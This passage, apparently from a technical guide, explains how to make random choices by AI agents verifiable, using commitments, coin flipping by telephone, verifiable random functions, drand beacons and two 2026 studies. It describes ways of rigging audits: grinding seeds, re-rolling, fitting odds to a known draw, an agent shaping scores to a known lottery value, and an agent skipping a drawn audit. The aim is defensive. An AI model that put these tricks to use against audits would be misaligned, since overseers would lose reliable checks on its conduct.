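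A hash is binding because nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash, but it does not always hide the text. Suppose an operator chooses action "B" and publishes the SHA-256 hash of that letter, which begins df7e70e5. An opponent who knows that the action is either "A" or "B" can hash both letters. The hash of "A" begins 559aead0, so the secret must be "B".

As with logged draws, the remedy is to hash the letter together with a *nonce*, a long random value used only once. The operator later publishes the letter and the nonce, and anyone can hash them and compare the result with the commitment.

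### A protocol with one secret

Committing to an action only proves that the operator chose it in advance. To show that chance made the choice, the operator commits to a random seed and lets the seed determine the draw:

1. The host generates a random seed and a nonce, and publishes their joint hash.
2. The agent fixes the options, the odds and the mapping, and the host records them under a decision identifier.
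3. The host computes the draw from the seed and the identifier, using the keyed hash described earlier with the seed as its key.
4. The host or the agent carries out the selected action.
5. When secrecy no longer matters, the host publishes the seed and the nonce, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

Here is the protocol for claim 4471. The hashes, seed and nonce are invented, and the table shows only their first eight characters.

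| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Publish the commitment | 5c07e1b4… |
| Fix the decision | claim-4471-audit; audit if draw < 0.25, otherwise skip |
| Compute the keyed hash | 1e429e0a… |
| Convert it to a draw | 507,682,314 / 4,294,967,296 = 0.118204 |
| Act | audit |
| Reveal the seed and nonce | 9d41f6c2… and 70be3a58… |

The keyed hash is a number in base 16. Its first eight digits are 507,682,314 in decimal, and dividing that by 16^8, the number of possible eight-digit values, gives a draw between 0 and 1, in this case 0.118204. A checker hashes the revealed seed and nonce, checks that the result begins 5c07e1b4, then recomputes the draw and confirms that it selects an audit.

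The nonce matters when someone could guess the seed, as with the date-based master seeds in Foster's experiment. If the seed is 256 random bits, the nonce is only a precaution. One seed can serve a whole day of decisions, like the host's keys in the last section.

This protocol stops the agent from choosing odds to suit the draw, as long as the host withholds the number until the odds are fixed. It also stops outsiders from predicting the draw and the operator from replacing the seed afterwards. But the operator knows the seed from the start, so it can still cheat in two ways.

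An operator who can foresee the decision identifiers can try many seeds before committing to one, and the commitment to the chosen seed will still be valid. At an audit rate of 0.25, a random seed leaves ten particular claims unaudited with probability $0.75^{10}$, or 5.6 percent, so the operator would find a suitable seed after about 18 tries. Fixing the results of 20 fair coin tosses would take about a million tries, which a laptop can do in seconds.

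The operator can also compute the draw before anyone has fixed the odds. With a draw of 0.118204, lowering the audit rate from 0.25 to 0.10 changes the result from an audit to a skip. The operator can show that the odds weren't chosen to fit the draw by publishing them before it generates the seed, provided the policy is known in advance. If the agent works out the odds during a task, the draw must depend on an input that doesn't exist until the odds are fixed.

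### Adding a number from someone else

That ingredient can come from another person, such as an auditor. Once the operator has published its commitment and fixed the odds, the auditor sends a random number $r$ between 0 and 1. The host adds it to its own number $u$ and keeps only the part after the decimal point:

$$d = (u + r) \bmod 1.$$

If $u$ is 0.118204 and the auditor sends 0.731990, the final draw is 0.850194 and the auditor does not check the claim. The sum modulo 1 is uniform if either number is uniform and independent of the other, so only one contributor needs to be honest.

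The order is essential because the operator could search for a seed that gave the result it wanted if the auditor sent $r$ first. If the operator revealed $u$ first, the auditor could choose $r$ to get its own preferred result.

The same sum protects a host that has to use another company's random-number server. The host adds its own number, which it keeps secret until the server has responded. If only the host's owner needs convincing, though, generating the whole draw locally is simpler.

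The idea goes back to *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (Blum, 1981). Alice and Bob have just divorced, live in different cities and want to toss a coin over the phone for the car. Bob doesn't want to call heads and then have to take Alice's word that he lost.

In the simplest version, Alice picks a whole number $x$ and sends Bob $f(x)$, where $f$ is a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Bob guesses whether $x$ is even or odd, and Alice then reveals $x$. Her message commits her to a number before she hears the guess. But the function must also hide whether $x$ is even or odd, and Blum was not sure that such functions exist.

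He therefore used squares. Bob multiplies two secret prime numbers, each of which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Suppose he picks 7 and 11 and sends Alice their product, 77. Alice picks 9, squares it to get 81, divides by 77 and sends Bob the remainder, 4. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder, and they form two pairs, 9 with 68 and 2 with 75. A simple calculation called the Jacobi symbol gives +1 for one pair and −1 for the other. Bob guesses which pair Alice's number came from. His chance of being right is exactly one in two, however much computing power he has, because the remainder fits both pairs equally well.

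Alice could cheat by announcing 2 instead of 9 after hearing the guess, but she would first have to find the 2. Anyone who knows both numbers can subtract them to get 7, which is one of Bob's secret primes. Switching her answer is therefore as hard as factoring Bob's number. That is trivial for 77, so Blum used a product of two 80-digit primes. (Computers can now factor numbers of that size, and a modern system would usually commit with a hash.)

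### When one side refuses to reveal

Someone always learns the result first. Once the auditor has sent $r$, the operator can compute the draw, and if it dislikes the result, it can claim that its server crashed and ask to start again. Suppose the two sides are tossing a fair coin and the operator gets one free retry. It wins the first toss half the time and otherwise has another even chance:

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac34.$$

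This is the re-roll described earlier, done by the operator instead of the agent. With an audit probability of 0.25, an operator who redrew once after every "audit" would audit only one claim in sixteen.

Blum anticipated that Alice might dislike the result and claim that Bob's guess never arrived. In his protocol, the two sides therefore sign their messages, and each message names its transaction. If one party stops halfway, the other can take the signed messages to a judge, who orders the party that stopped to finish.

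Without a judge, no two-party protocol with a fixed number of rounds can remove the advantage completely, as Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*. At every point in the exchange, each party must have a default result to announce if the other goes silent. The two defaults are independent before the first message and must agree by the end, so the chance that they agree must rise noticeably at some step. A party that checks its own default at that step can quit when the result looks bad.

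If the final results agree with probability at least $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ and the protocol has $r$ rounds, at least one party can shift the other's result away from even odds by

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{4r+1}$$

or more. When the two sides always agree, $\varepsilon$ is one half, so the shift is at least $1/(8r+2)$. That is 1.2 percentage points for ten rounds and about 0.12 points for a hundred.

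These are lower limits, and an actual protocol can do worse. Cleve described one in which the parties toss many coins in sequence and take the majority. If one party quits, the other replaces the missing tosses with its own. With 101 tosses, a party that quits at the first toss that goes against it raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 54 percent. This is much better than 75 percent, but a hundred rounds of messages is a lot for one decision by an agent.

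Simpler remedies make refusal unattractive instead of harmless:

- *A default outcome.* If the operator doesn't reveal its seed by the deadline, the claim counts as selected for an audit. This is enough on its own when everybody knows which result the operator would rather avoid.
- *A penalty.* Suppose skipping an audit saves the operator $100. After drawing "audit", a retry would give it a 75 percent chance of a skip, worth $75 on average, so a fine of more than $75 removes the temptation.
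- *One name per decision.* The operator may commit only once under each claim number, so a restart keeps the original commitment.

The remedies work best together. A default outcome achieves little if the operator can abandon "claim-4471-audit" and open "claim-4471-audit-new".

### Verifiable random functions

Publishing a seed exposes every draw that depends on it. An operator that wants to prove Monday's draw without revealing Tuesday's would need a separate seed and commitment for each decision. A *verifiable random function* makes this unnecessary. Goldberg, Reyzin and colleagues describe it in *Verifiable Random Functions (VRFs)* as the public-key version of a keyed hash.

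The operator generates a secret key and publishes the matching public key. For the input "claim-4471-audit", the secret key gives one output and a proof that the output is correct. The host converts the output to a draw. Anyone with the public key can check the proof without learning the secret key. The public key commits the operator to all future draws, because proving two different outputs for the same input should be infeasible.

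The outputs look random only to people without the secret key. Goldberg and colleagues point out that the key's owner can always compute them. An operator that knows next week's claim numbers could therefore generate many keys and publish the one that suits it, as it could with seeds. It could also withhold a proof it disliked.

A dishonest operator might build a defective key on purpose. In *On the (Un)biasability of Existing Verifiable Random Functions*, Carnemolla, Catalano and colleagues point out that the original definition of these functions guarantees nothing about the outputs of such keys. They examined designs whose security proofs do not treat a hash as an ideal random function, and found ways to bias nearly all of them. In one attack, the operator chooses the key so that the output depends only on a weighted sum of the input's bits. With 256-bit inputs, this leaves only about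 33,000 possible outputs, so the operator can guess the result far more often than should be possible.

A builder can avoid this problem by using the elliptic-curve version that Goldberg and colleagues specify and switching on its optional check of the public key. The outputs then look random even if the owner made the key dishonestly, provided that the input was unpredictable. If the operator could foresee the claim number, the input should also contain a number from someone else. Goldberg and colleagues' RSA version is safe only when the owner generates its key honestly.

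### Public randomness beacons

An auditor who has to send a number for every decision may be slow or unavailable. A *randomness beacon*, which publishes a fresh random value on a fixed schedule, can supply the numbers instead. The operator can specify in advance which future value it will use.

The best-known example is drand, a program that several organizations run together. According to drand, each operator holds part of a secret key, and a minimum number of them, the threshold, must contribute to produce a value, so no operator can produce one alone. Anyone can then verify the result. The League of Entropy, the group behind the public service, includes Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL and the Ethereum Foundation. *We are thrilled to announce the General Availability* (drand, 2023) introduced quicknet, a newer network that issues a value every three seconds and ran on the League's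 23 nodes at the time.

A beacon with many operators avoids Cleve's limit, which applies only when at least half of the participants may cheat. The user has to trust that the number of colluding operators is below the threshold, because a group that reached it could compute future values and sell them to someone who wanted to rig a draw.

Public randomness from other sources needs the same scrutiny. Ethereum, for instance, combines contributions from the computers that propose its blocks into a random value called RANDAO. The last contributors in each period can see the value so far and withhold their own contributions, which gives them the same advantage as a party that refuses to reveal.

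A beacon value is public as soon as it appears, so an agent should not use it directly for a secret decision. If a security patrol chose its server from the beacon alone, an attacker could make the same calculation. The host can keep the draw secret by combining the beacon value with a seed to which it has already committed:

$$u = \frac{H(\text{seed},\ \text{decision identifier and beacon value})}{2^{256}}.$$

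The operator fixes the seed, the odds and the mapping, then waits for the beacon value it named. Because that value doesn't exist when the operator fixes the seed, it cannot search for a convenient one. Outsiders don't have the seed, so they cannot compute the draw. The operator still learns the result before anyone else, so this design also needs a rule for seeds that the operator never reveals.

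### Committing before an agent scores its options

*Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) describes a system that uses a commitment to guard against the agent, whereas the systems so far mainly guard against a dishonest operator. It is meant for regulated decisions such as detecting fraud. The agent scores a list of candidates drawn up by other software, and a fixed program then picks some of them with a weighted lottery.

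An agent that knew the lottery's random value could adjust its scores so that its favored candidate's share of the interval contained that value. The system therefore commits to the value before the agent starts scoring and reveals it only when the lottery runs, in a program outside the agent's control. This follows the same principle as fixing the odds before the draw.

de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tried five attacks on the full system and on versions with one safeguard removed or changed, using 15 tasks from three financial settings. They conclude that showing the random value to the scoring agent made the system measurably more vulnerable to attacks that probe the randomness. Their averages don't show this. Across all attacks, the success rate was 45.3 percent with the value hidden and also 45.3 percent with the value exposed.

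Those averages could conceal an increase in the one attack aimed at the randomness. As described, however, that attack only alternates how the agent scales its scores from run to run and never uses the exposed value, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much the commitment helps. A proper test would have used an attacker that read the value and calculated scores to match it.

The paper names no language model, and its attacks are fixed ways of altering scores or explanations. The candidates in its tasks are called "financial AI agents", but they are only lists of features such as risk and speed. The paper also assumes that nobody tampers with the source of the random values. Its results therefore don't show how a live language model agent would behave, or what would happen if the operator were dishonest.

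### Drawing an audit sample that nobody can abandon

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) deals directly with a dishonest operator. Its protocol, NoCherry, is for someone who holds private data, such as the secret questions of an AI benchmark, and wants to prove its quality by revealing a random sample. The obvious way to cheat is to reveal only the good items.

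The data holder hashes each item with a random nonce and signs the complete list of hashes. It sends the list to several independent servers, which record when it arrived. A drand value generated after that selects the sample. The data holder reveals the selected items, and anyone can check that they match their hashes and that the drand value selected them.

The signed list also names the current drand round, and the value issued two rounds later determines the sample. Suppose the holder signs just after round 1000 appears at 12:00:00. The sample then depends on the value from round 1002, issued at 12:00:06, and a server rejects any list that arrives after 12:00:05. As long as one of the required servers reports the time honestly, the holder cannot get a list accepted if it wrote that list after seeing the value.

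Naming the round in the list keeps the servers in agreement about which one to use. Karamuk and colleagues also tested a version in which each server used the next value after the list reached it. When the list's arrival times differed by up to three seconds, the three servers chose different rounds in 211 of 420 trials, which would have let a dishonest holder pick from more than one sample. When the list named the round, all 807 accepted submissions used the correct one.

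A data holder could still register several versions of its list and show only the luckiest. If each attempt catches a cheater with probability $P$, the chance of escaping at least once in $g$ attempts is

$$1 - P^g.$$

Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the sample contains 100. With one attempt, the holder has a 35 percent chance of drawing a sample with no bad items and escaping detection. If the holder can secretly make five attempts and choose which one to report, that chance rises to 88 percent.

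NoCherry limits this by giving each audit a name. The auditor and the data holder agree on the name beforehand, and an honest server accepts only one list under each name. After the draw, the auditor asks all the required servers what they hold under that name instead of relying on what the holder sends. If they hold a list, the audit uses it and fails unless the holder reveals every selected item. A holder who abandons the audit after a bad draw therefore fails it. The drawback is that a real failure at one server also makes the audit fail.

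Names matter even when penalties are high. If an audit catches a single bad item 10 percent of the time, a penalty of nine times the gain makes cheating unprofitable on average. With five hidden attempts, the cheater is caught only if all five catch the item, which happens once in 100,000 cases, so the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain. But names only help if the auditor insists on the one agreed in advance, because a dishonest holder can freely create new keys and names.

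An agent builder could adapt the design by registering the decision identifier, options, odds and mapping instead of the list of data. The claim number would be the name, and the drand value two rounds later would supply the draw. This would delay each decision by a few seconds, which is acceptable for an insurance claim but too slow for a busy security patrol. In the tests that used the sender's own clock to help set the round, half of the receipts took longer than 4.2 seconds and a tenth took longer than 6.0.

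Karamuk and colleagues ran three servers on a local test system with the live drand network. They did not test language model agents or servers in distant places. Measurements from their first planned use, a benchmark for video models, are still to come.

### From a proven draw to the right action

All these protocols prove which number came up, but none of them makes the agent act on it. In the first example, the revealed seed shows that the draw for claim 4471 was 0.118204 and that the mapping called for an audit. If the agent skipped the audit, the seed proves that it overrode the draw, but only after the operator reveals the seed, and by then the operator may have paid the claim.

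To ensure that the action follows from the draw, the host has to carry out the action itself or block every other one. An outsider who doesn't trust the operator also needs evidence that the action took place, such as the auditor's report on the claim. A commitment also doesn't show that the odds were right or that the list of options was complete. Karamuk and colleagues note the same limit in their samples, which can reveal bad items in the registered data but not items the holder left out.

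Many agents don't need this cryptography. If an agent randomizes only for its owner's benefit and the owner runs the host, it needs only a good generator and a host that fixes the odds before drawing. The table gives the simplest design for each threat. An operator facing several threats has to combine the designs.

| Threat | Cheapest sufficient design |
|---|---|
| The agent fits its odds or mapping to the number | The host records both before it draws |
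| An outsider predicts the draw | A cryptographic generator on the host, with its key secret until the decision is over |
| Another company's tool server returns chosen values | A draw on the host, or a secret number from the host added to the server's |
| The operator changes the seed after the decision | A published commitment to the seed, which the operator opens later |
| The operator tries many seeds, or fits the odds to a draw it can compute | A number from an auditor or a beacon, issued after the seed and the odds are fixed |
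| The operator refuses to reveal, or starts again | One agreed name per decision, with the unwelcome result as the default |
| The operator must prove one draw while keeping later ones secret | A verifiable random function with a later beacon value in its input |
| The agent takes a different action | The host carries out the drawn action or blocks the others |
| The operator takes a different action | Outside evidence of what was done, compared with the revealed draw |
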